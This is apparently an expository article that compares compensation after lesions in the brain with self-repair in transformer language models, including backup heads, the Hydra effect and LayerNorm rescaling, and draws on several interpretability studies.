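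Firing rates fell back during sleep, but in the rats with a closed eye, firing recovered while they were awake and active, and sleep suppressed the recovery. Two animals tested the same amount of time after an injury could therefore be at different stages of recovery if one had slept more.

The overshoot in barrel cortex has several possible causes. In layer 2/3 it seems to come from stronger input from layer 4, because the ratio between the two layers only returned to its original value. In layer 5, the bursting cells' responses to the neighbouring, untrimmed whiskers roughly doubled by day 10, from 0.23 to 0.48 spikes per stimulus. As these cells' synapses grew past their normal strength, they did not all grow by the same factor, which suggests a process other than simple scaling. Glazewski and colleagues think Hebbian plasticity may be involved in these cells. If so, the increase could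 reflect the greater importance of the mouse's remaining whiskers.

Overshoot also makes lesion studies harder to interpret. An animal might perform badly only because its surviving circuits have become too excitable, and an experimenter could mistake that deficit for the loss of a function the destroyed area performed. Glazewski and colleagues suggest that scaling up slowly may be safer for the brain, since a fast process could drive neurons into damaging overactivity.

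### Why frozen models do not have this problem

Homeostatic plasticity requires a neuron's recent activity to leave a trace that can change the neuron's synapses or excitability. GPT-2 small keeps no such trace between runs, and its weights are frozen. If a researcher ablates the same head in a million runs, the later layers respond by the same rules in the last run as in the first. Restoring the head causes no overshoot, because the later layers have not adapted to its absence.

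LayerNorm superficially resembles synaptic scaling because it too can multiply many signals by a common factor. But it recalculates that factor at each position in the text from the residual stream at that position, so the same input always gives the same output. Synaptic scaling, by contrast, changes how a neuron responds to the same input the next day.

The surviving parts of an ablated model can therefore produce different outputs, but each part still responds the same way to any given input. A researcher can wait a month between ablations, or do them in any order, without changing the results. Only training the model after an ablation would change the surviving weights and bring back the problem that lesion studies face.

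## What happens when part of a transformer is removed?

If GPT-2 compensates for a missing head, it must do so within a single run. Wang and colleagues discovered this kind of compensation in 2022 while tracing how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### The indirect object circuit

The missing word is the sentence's indirect object, the person who receives the drink. A simple rule for finding it is to list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. GPT-2 small behaves as if it followed this rule. Wang and colleagues tested it on over 100,000 such sentences and found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

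They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. In a separate test of copying, the name fed into a name-mover head was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

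Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads that did the same job. The drop was only 5%, which surprised them. Other heads were now raising the logit of "Mary", and the researchers labelled the eight with the most direct influence "backup name movers".

The eight backups play different roles in the intact model. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The backups are in the last three layers, and those in the tenth cannot respond to the loss of a name mover. Two of the name movers are in that same layer and the third is in the eleventh, so their output never reaches these backups. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their influence after the ablation, regardless of how much that influence had grown.

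### What the backups contribute

Gong and colleagues measured a larger loss for the same three heads, 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, or 11%, but they used a different method. They replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and used one sentence template. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, which removes the identity of the name but keeps the information that a name comes next.

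Both losses are much smaller than the name movers' direct contribution in the intact model. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the three heads directly contributed 2.52 of the 2.57-logit margin. If removing them had changed nothing else, the margin would have dropped to 0.05, almost an even choice between "Mary" and "John". The rest of the network made up for 2.24 of the 2.52 logits lost.

The eight backups supplied only about half of this. Their combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The model's other 133 heads changed just as much, from opposing the right name by 0.77 to supporting it by 0.39. (Both changes include some rescaling by the final LayerNorm.)

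Gong and colleagues also compared the loss from ablating each head separately with the loss from ablating a whole group together:

| Heads ablated | Separate losses added up | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group seems unimportant while the other still works. The last row gives the ratio of 1.9 mentioned earlier, whereas the losses from removing random groups of the same size roughly add up. With all eleven heads removed, the model still preferred the right name on 71% of prompts, so other components must also be able to do part of the task.

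A head can contribute more after an ablation without helping to maintain performance. To test whether the backups do help, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, perhaps because other heads made up some of this loss too. When the researchers instead held a different set of eight heads at their normal outputs, the further drop was 0.90. They had chosen these heads because ablating them did more damage once the name movers were gone. Only four of the eight were on the original list, so the documented backups are only some of the heads that compensate.

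### The Hydra effect

The indirect object experiments used one narrow sentence pattern and a small model. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, repeated this for 15 different prompts, and averaged the results.

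They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred token with its total effect. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that rely on it. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would give a substantially different order from ranking them by the other.

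The measures disagreed because later layers changed their output. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 then contributed much more to the preferred token. The other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated by lowering the preferred token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

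They measured the compensation by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and comparing the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit explained 92% of the variation between prompts, so the compensation was predictable. The slope of the line, rather than the 92%, shows how complete the compensation was, and it was below one for every layer past the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 2.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6.

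The pattern was different at either end of the network. Early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them did a lot of damage because later layers depend on their output. The effect of the last few layers was almost all direct, since few layers come after them.

### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, each of which contains many heads. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda asked whether a model also compensates for the loss of a single head on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. In the earlier example, removing a direct effect of 0.5 lowered the logit by 0.2, so the self-repair was 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect. By the same calculation, the self-repair for GPT-2's three name movers was the 2.24 logits that the rest of the network restored,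 measured on the margin between the two names.

Self-repair can also exceed the head's contribution or be negative. If the logit in the example rose by 0.1, the self-repair would be 0.6. If the logit fell by 0.7, the self-repair would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda regard a negative value as downstream breakage, in which later components do worse because they relied on the missing head.

They measured self-repair in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They ablated one attention head at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on unrelated text. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

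Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, so it is not limited to one task or model family. The repair was incomplete, and ablating these heads usually still caused a small but noticeable drop. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, although only the final normalization comes after them.

The amount of compensation varied greatly from one token to the next. Rushing and Nanda examined four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. On average, the model compensated for two of these heads, but on individual tokens it restored anywhere from almost nothing to much more than the head had contributed. Another head often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect poorly predicted how much the logit would change when the head was removed. Removing single heads did not give cleaner results than removing whole layers, though the researchers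 had suspected it would because removing a whole layer seemed too drastic.

This makes it hard to state a typical percentage. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on each of two tokens, and after an ablation one token's logit falls by 0.5 while the other's rises by 0.5. The model repaired none of the loss on the first token and twice the loss on the second, but the average change is zero, the same as if it had fully repaired both. Percentages for single tokens can become extreme when the direct effect is small. If the direct effect is 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.2, the repair comes to 2,100%. Rushing and Nanda found that such extreme values made the fraction of direct effect restored an unhelpful summary.

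### Heads that seem to go unrepaired

Rushing and Nanda also noticed that the models did not seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict whatever followed it, so after "Honus Wagner" has appeared once, a second "Honus" leads the model to predict "Wagner". Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may depend on these heads to do their basic jobs on every input and have nothing else that could take over. They call the observation anecdotal and give no measurements.

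In Gong and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, ablating the circuit's induction heads reduced the margin between "Mary" and "John" by 1.34 logits, and ablating its S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31. Ablating the name movers reduced it by only 0.28, even though they write almost the whole answer. Damage to the earlier steps of the task evidently hurts the model's performance much more.

Some compensation may still have occurred, because the losses could have been larger without it. Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair is of little use here because it compares the loss with a head's direct effect, and these heads work mainly by influencing later heads. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results cover only the repair of direct effects.

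Gong and colleagues also studied induction in eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten others that had become more important once those four were gone. On sequences of repeated tokens, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ablating the same four with ten random heads, so some other heads do support the behaviour when the main ones are missing. But in three of the eight models, the ten next-strongest induction heads mattered even more than the selected ten. Models may simply spread induction over many heads that are always active, which would protect them without any head having to change.

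### Does repair weaken in larger models?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that self-repair decreased with model size on the indirect object task. If it had increased, ablation would be less informative in larger models. They tested six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between them are more likely to come from size.

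In each model, Gupta and colleagues identified the heads that retrieve the right name and set more and more of them to zero. The same number of heads may contribute more in one model than in another, so they compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had together directly contributed 0.5 logits. That is roughly 12% of the normal margin in both the smallest and the largest model.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
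|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Made up by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The smallest model slightly overcompensated for the loss, while the largest made up about a quarter of it. Part of the difference comes from heads that oppose the right name in the intact model and do so less after the ablation. This opposition was much stronger in the smallest model to begin with. The other heads also responded less in larger models. In a test with a somewhat bigger loss, they offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. This share was high in the three smallest models and about a tenth in the three largest, so it did not shrink steadily with size.

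Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second model family, OPT, but both tests used the indirect object task. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of its losses on factual prompts, far more than the largest Pythia model did. The two experiments differ in task, training and the amount removed, so their results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that size alone does not determine how much a model compensates. All the models in these experiments had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest current models could behave differently.

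Ablation is an unnatural event for a model, and compensation might depend on how extreme the damage is. Gupta and colleagues therefore also damaged the retrieval heads of Pythia-410M more mildly, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers. This technique, called quantization, normally reduces the memory and computation a model needs, but here the researchers deliberately did it badly. Ten heads together lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up about two thirds of the loss, even though the damaged heads were still running.

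### Repair inside a head

Compensation can also happen within one attention head, where an experiment that removes the whole head would miss it. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head scores every position in the text, then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to one, so if one score drops, the other positions receive more weight.

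Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions that both hold the value 1, and no weight to a third position that holds 0. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If an experimenter suppresses the score of one position, its weight moves to the other, and the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only if the experimenter suppresses both. Each position would seem irrelevant if tested separately, as the name movers and their backups do. Edin and colleagues report this effect in models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families.

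### Responses that make the damage worse

Later components do not always compensate. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. When the researchers weakened the signal from these neurons, 68 of the 81 later units they examined responded reliably. Of these, 52 counteracted the loss and 16 added to it. The researchers had chosen the 81 units for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ among other components.

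*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added, even when nothing is ablated. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern cannot explain how it withstands the loss of its name movers.

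## How much does normalization compensate?

Cortex and transformers both divide signals by a measure of overall activity. When one signal disappears, the divisor shrinks and the remaining signals grow, although no synapse or weight has changed. We can calculate how much of a loss this could offset, but researchers who have measured its share of the compensation in transformers report figures from almost nothing to about a third.

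### Dividing by the pool

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, proposed a modified model of the primary visual cortex (V1) because simpler models did not fully explain how its neurons respond. In the standard normalization equation, neuron $i$ has the response $\gamma s_i^{\,n} / (\rho^{\,n} + \sum_k s_k^{\,n})$, where $s_i$ is its input drive and the sum runs over a pool that includes the neuron itself. The gain $\gamma$ sets the largest possible response, and $\rho$ is the drive at which a neuron alone in its pool would reach half that maximum. In V1, the exponent $n$ is about 2, according to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*. *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* puts $\rho$ in V1 at about 0.1, on a scale where drives run from 0 to 1.

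Much of the evidence comes from changing what an animal sees. As an image gains contrast, a neuron's response levels off, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow together. A neuron that prefers vertical stripes also responds less to them when horizontal stripes are added, because these drive other neurons in the pool. The equation also explains why many V1 neurons respond less when an image spreads beyond the centre of their receptive field. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* reports that a model with normalization predicted the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images better than simpler models without it.

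The equation implies that neurons compensate for one another. Suppose the gain is 100, the constant is 10, the exponent is 1, and three neurons each receive a drive of 30. Each responds at 100 × 30 / (10 + 90) = 30, for a total of 90. If one neuron is removed from the pool, the other two each rise to 100 × 30 / (10 + 60), or about 43. The total falls to about 86, but it would have fallen to 60 if their responses had not changed.

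The survivors have made up for about 86% of the lost response. In general, if $P$ is the sum of $s_k^{\,n}$ over the surviving neurons, the share they make up is

$$\frac{P}{\rho^{\,n} + P}$$

Compensation is therefore nearly complete only when the drives are strong compared with the constant. If each of the three neurons had a drive of 3 instead of 30, the surviving neurons would make up for only 6/16 of the loss, or about 38%. A lesion might reduce the total response to a bright, clear image only slightly, but reduce the response to a faint one much more.

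Normalization can restore the total response without restoring the lost information. It increases every surviving neuron's response by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the lost neuron was the only one that responded to upward motion, the others cannot replace that signal by responding more strongly to everything else.

### When the pool does not shrink

The compensation also depends on which signals the normalization pool sums. The equation sums the neurons' input drives, and a neuron that an experimenter silences with light may still receive its usual input. If the cells that deliver the normalization receive those inputs directly, the divisor in the example stays at 100. The two remaining neurons then stay at 30 each, and the total falls to 60.

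*Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* describes a circuit that should behave differently, because the neurons' outputs feed a second population that inhibits them. A silenced neuron sends no output, so it drops out of the normalization pool. The two circuits can produce the same responses in an intact brain, so experiments that only change the image may not distinguish them, but silencing neurons could.

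Compensation also depends on which neurons belong to the pool. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* describes the usual assumption that the pool mixes neurons with many different preferences, so its total depends mainly on contrast. The macaque study instead found that the pool depends on orientation, with some features counting for more than others. If so, silencing a cluster of similar neurons would change the divisor more for some surviving neurons than for others, and their responses would not all grow by the same factor.

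The experiments that silenced part of the visual cortex of cats partly test whether normalization compensates. If the divisor sums the neurons' outputs, normalization can explain why the remaining neurons' preferences shifted towards the silenced neurons' preferred direction, because the silenced neurons would have added most to the divisor when that direction was shown. But balanced networks predict the same shift, and a smaller divisor alone cannot explain why some neurons responded less to that direction. A more direct test would silence a known share of the pool and compare the increase in the remaining neurons' responses with the equation's prediction at high and low contrast.

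Responses can also grow stronger after silencing without any compensation. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* concludes that feedback from other cortical areas widens the part of the visual field over which normalization acts in V1. Silencing those areas could therefore strengthen V1's response to a large image even though none of V1's own neurons were silenced.

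### The same division in a transformer

LayerNorm applies a similar operation to the residual stream. If the stream at one position in the text is a list of $d$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$ with mean $\mu$, LayerNorm turns each number into

$$a_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{S} + b_i, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

The model learns the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ in training, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm uses the same formula without subtracting the mean. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that everything except the division by $S$ is linear, so it can be folded into the neighbouring layers.

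RMSNorm is closer to the equation for cortex than it looks. Leaving out the learned weights, the square of each output is

$$y_i^2 = \frac{d\,x_i^2}{d\,\epsilon + \sum_j x_j^2}$$

This is divisive normalization with an exponent of 2 and a gain of $d$. Because $\epsilon$ is small, the squared outputs add up to almost exactly $d$, however much of the stream an ablation removes. RMSNorm therefore restores the size of the signal almost completely. But a logit also depends on the signal's direction, which rescaling does not change.

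### What rescaling does to a logit

Rushing and Nanda worked out the effect on a logit for the simplest case, an ablated head with no attention or MLP layer after it. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $u$ the fixed list of numbers that the model multiplies it by to get one token's logit. Leaving out constant terms, the logit is $u \cdot r / S$. The ablation changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale from $S$ to $S'$, so the new logit is

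$$\frac{u \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = u \cdot \Delta h / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the amplification of everything already in the stream. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the new scale makes slightly larger.

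Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablating the head reduces that effect to zero. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the scale offsets 38% of the head's direct effect.

The repair depends on the size of the existing logit, which may have little to do with what the head was doing. If the logit were 2, with the same head and ratio, it would fall by 0.47. The repair is complete when the head's direct effect, as a percentage of the logit, equals the percentage by which ablating the head shrinks the stream. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M can shrink the stream by around 5%. A direct effect of 0.5 is also 5% of a logit of 10, so in that case the logit would not change.

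The final normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from constant terms, so it can widen or narrow the gaps between logits but cannot change which token comes first. It therefore explains very little of the compensation for GPT-2's name movers. Without a response from later heads or MLPs, removing the name movers would have left almost no margin to amplify. Rescaling alone could have produced the measured margin only if the residual stream had shrunk to about a fortieth of its size.

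### Why the stream shrinks

An ablation usually shortens the stream because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. Suppose the rest of the stream has a length of 100 and a head adds 5 in the same direction, for a total of 105. Replacing the head's output with zero gives $S/S' = 1.05$. If the head's output were at right angles to the rest, the original length would be about 100.1 and the ratio would be about 1.001.

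Rushing and Nanda expect the alignment to be strongest on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, because other components are probably predicting the same token. They tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, out of a million tokens of ordinary text. The ratio exceeded 1 on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on other text. Output from other text adds a new signal to the stream, but that signal rarely points the same way as the rest of the stream, so it seldom restores the stream's original size.

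For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. In Pythia-160M, the last attention layer and the last MLP run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output, and only LayerNorm could have caused the repair. The ablation methods don't differ this way for every head; for one head in GPT-2 small, all three changed the scale by similar amounts.

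Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLP layers to cause nearly all self-repair. The LayerNorm result made them more cautious about treating self-repair as purposeful, because LayerNorm's contribution is a side effect of how ablation changes the size of the residual stream.

### Thirty percent of what?

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much LayerNorm contributes to self-repair in several models. After ablating a head, they measured how much the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers changed, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final LayerNorm. For many layers, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

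They treat this figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Some tokens gave extreme percentages, so they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each token's result between 0 and 100%. The cap makes the average ambiguous. An average of 30% could result from LayerNorm making up for 30% of the direct effect on every token, or for more than 100% of it on three tokens in ten and none of it on the others.

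The figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and LayerNorm supplies 0.15 of a total self-repair of 0.3, LayerNorm makes up for 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues reached a much lower figure, but for a different quantity. In their true-or-false task, they shifted the activation of the one or two most important neurons towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, rather than deleting anything. At the highest doses, they shifted it well past that value. They then asked whether rescaling could explain why certain later units changed their contribution to the answer.

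If rescaling were the only change, a unit's contribution would be multiplied by the ratio of the old scale to the new one, which is positive and so can't change the contribution's sign. One unit in Qwen2.5 contributed 2.86 logits against the correct answer on true statements. At the highest dose, the stream had grown, so the ratio was 0.89, and rescaling alone would have weakened this opposition by 0.315 logits. The unit's contribution actually rose by 6.94 logits, to 4.08 in favour of the correct answer, so rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change.

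That was the largest share among the three units they examined, one each in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. When they moved the neurons only as far as their values on the opposite statement, the largest share was 0.6%. In half the comparisons, rescaling would have changed the unit's contribution in the wrong direction.

This does not refute the estimate of 30%. Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with another, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream and makes it grow if the replacement is large enough. They say that experiments that delete a signal are different and still need a control for normalization. They also measured changes in individual units, whereas LayerNorm amplifies every unit at once. In the example with a logit of 10, a unit that contributes 1 logit gains only 0.02 from rescaling. The total gain of 0.2 is the sum of many such small increases, so normalization can affect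 the logit considerably while explaining almost none of any single unit's response.

### Freezing the scale

A more direct approach is to stop the scale from changing. Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor of every LayerNorm in the intact GPT-2 small, then reused those values while ablating the name movers. This also prevents rescaling inside earlier layers from affecting what later heads receive.

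Ablating a backup head did more damage once the name movers were gone. For the eight documented backups, this increase was on average 81% as large with the normalization scales frozen as with them free to change. Normalization was therefore involved in only about a fifth of the increase.

The other heads changed in the opposite direction, with their average increase falling from near zero to clearly negative once the scales were frozen. Rescaling had apparently made many unrelated heads look slightly more important after the ablation. Without it, the backups were easier to pick out. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 98% of the time, up from 94%.

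Normalization can also make an ablation more harmful. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two models whose residual streams have a few entries far larger than the rest. The experimenters set four of these entries to zero at the inputs to the full-attention layers, then tested the models on four tasks that involve finding information in text.

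| | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after deletion, scale free to change | 4.49% | 28.91% |
| Average score after deletion, scale frozen | 15.23% | 22.27% |

The smaller model scored 28.91% before the deletion, and freezing the scale recovered part of the loss, so rescaling did harm. A plausible reason is that removing such large entries greatly shrinks the divisor, which makes the remaining entries much larger than later layers normally receive. In the larger model, rescaling helped overall. The experimenters froze the scale only where they deleted the entries and let all later computation run normally, so these scores also include the effects of any other compensation.

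How much normalization compensates varies across these results. It can make up for a substantial part of a head's direct effect when the correct token already has a high logit, but it compensates little when the ablated heads provide nearly all of the margin between two answers, as GPT-2's name movers do.

### Models without LayerNorm

Researchers can also remove the division altogether. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) first did this in GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing scale $S$ with a fixed average in one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so it could adjust.

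The models still predicted text nearly as well as the best version with LayerNorm, with a loss only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher on a filtered version of the Pile. Without the filter, the largest model's average loss jumped from 2.4 to 130, apparently because it became far too confident on a very small number of texts. Unlike the fixed average, normalization limits how large the final signal can get.

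In a model without LayerNorm, $S/S'$ is always 1, so a head's direct effect is the same whether the scale is held fixed or free to change. In ordinary models, the two values can differ a lot. In the earlier example, the direct effect is 0.5 with the scale fixed and 0.31 with it free. Baroni and colleagues compared the two values for every head in GPT-2 small, using the correct token's logit on 1,000 passages of text. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect with the scale free to change. After they removed LayerNorm, the gap was zero.

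The 49% counts gaps in both directions and includes heads that barely affect the logit, so it doesn't measure compensation. But it shows that the usual way of calculating a direct effect, which fixes the scale, can be far off for a single head. Measurements of self-repair also depend on whether the scale is fixed, because LayerNorm's response counts as self-repair if it is and as part of the direct effect if the scale is free to change.

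Ablating the same head in GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm would be a useful test of how much compensation comes from components other than LayerNorm. The comparison would be imperfect because the extra training used to remove LayerNorm also changes the weights. Baroni and colleagues found, for instance, that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which earlier work had linked to LayerNorm, are inactive in the models without it.

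### What each system can adjust

The two kinds of normalization use similar arithmetic but differ in what they pool and in which parts of the calculation can change.

| | Divisive normalization in cortex | LayerNorm and RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| What the pool contains | Other neurons, some of which may count for more than others | Every number in the residual stream at one position, with equal weight |
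| Effect of the constant | Limits compensation when drives are weak | Almost none |
| Time to take effect | The circuit needs time to settle | A single step of the calculation |
| What can change after a loss | The pooled activity, and possibly the pool's weights and the constant | Only the scale $S$ |

In a transformer, a head affects the divisor only through what it adds to the residual stream, not as a member of the normalization pool. Removing a head may therefore hardly change the divisor if the head's output is small or points away from the rest of the stream. LayerNorm also treats each position in the text separately, whereas a visual neuron's pool can include neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of an image.

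The delay in cortex depends on the stimulus. Heeger (1993) calculated that the model responds to a new image with a burst of activity before normalization takes full effect. The burst lasts longer when contrast is low. If normalization settles in a similar way after part of the pool falls silent, compensation would be slower and less complete for low-contrast images.

The brain may also be able to change the normalization settings. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* describes recent models in which normalization pools adapt to the task and context. In the example with three neurons, the total response fell from 90 to about 86 because the constant stayed at 10. Lowering the constant to about 6.7 would bring the total back to 90. This would be fast compensation if it came from ongoing activity, and plastic recovery if it came from a change in synapses or excitability. In a frozen transformer,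 $\epsilon$ and the learned weights stay the same no matter how long the head is missing.

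## Do compensating components switch on, or were they already active?

Normalization cannot explain why particular heads and neurons change what they contribute after an ablation. Such a component may be a spare that does almost nothing until another part fails, or it may have been counteracting that part all along and stop when that part is removed. Two papers from 2026 defend these accounts, partly with evidence from the same heads in GPT-2 small.

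### Erasure

Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that reads its output subtracts $0.7x$. Together they raise the logit by $0.3x$. If a researcher replaces the first component's output with zero, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 70% of the loss, although no other component has started adding to the logit in the first one's place.

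Rushing and Nanda, who give this example, call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure". For anti-erasure to occur, the later component must respond to the earlier one. If a third component drove both, ablating the first would leave the subtraction in place and the logit would fall by the full $x$.

One attention head in GPT-2 small behaves this way when the model completes the sentence about Mary and John. Callum McDougall and his collaborators found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, which they called copy suppression. When the name movers promote "Mary", the head reduces their effect. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses the right answer less.

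Individual neurons can compensate by weakening an opposing effect they already had. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, then took the tokens where that layer compensated most and found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation on each one. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would not have revealed the neuron's opposing effect.

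A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, on over 40% of the tokens examined, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the most helpful neurons varied from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the last layer's neurons change a little, in ways that mostly cancel out.

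Patrawala and colleagues found adjacent layers that partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, and this cancellation can also look like self-repair. If a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next layer cancels 0.3 of it, ablating the first layer may lower the logit by only 0.7, which would be an apparent self-repair of 30%.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares two states of a model, so it cannot show whether a component responds gradually or switches on at some point in between. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. In their true-or-false task, every statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts and has the opposite answer. They call the one or two neurons that matter most for the answer the core. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

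$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's value. At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At −1, it takes its value from the partner statement. At 0, it takes the midpoint between these two values, which is the same for both statements and so carries no information about which is true.

Every ordinary ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose. Suppose its activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner, so that $a(\lambda) = 4 + 2\lambda$. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than only removing the signal. Replacing the activation with an average value gives a dose near 0 overall, but not on every input. For one of GPT-2's name movers, Ahmad and colleagues found that using the average gave a dose outside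 the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

They then measured how much a later unit contributes to the correct answer at each dose. To do so, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between "true" and "false" fell. (Most of the units are single neurons, and the rest are directions in the output of a head or an MLP layer.) Their proposed law is that this contribution changes along a straight line:

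$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

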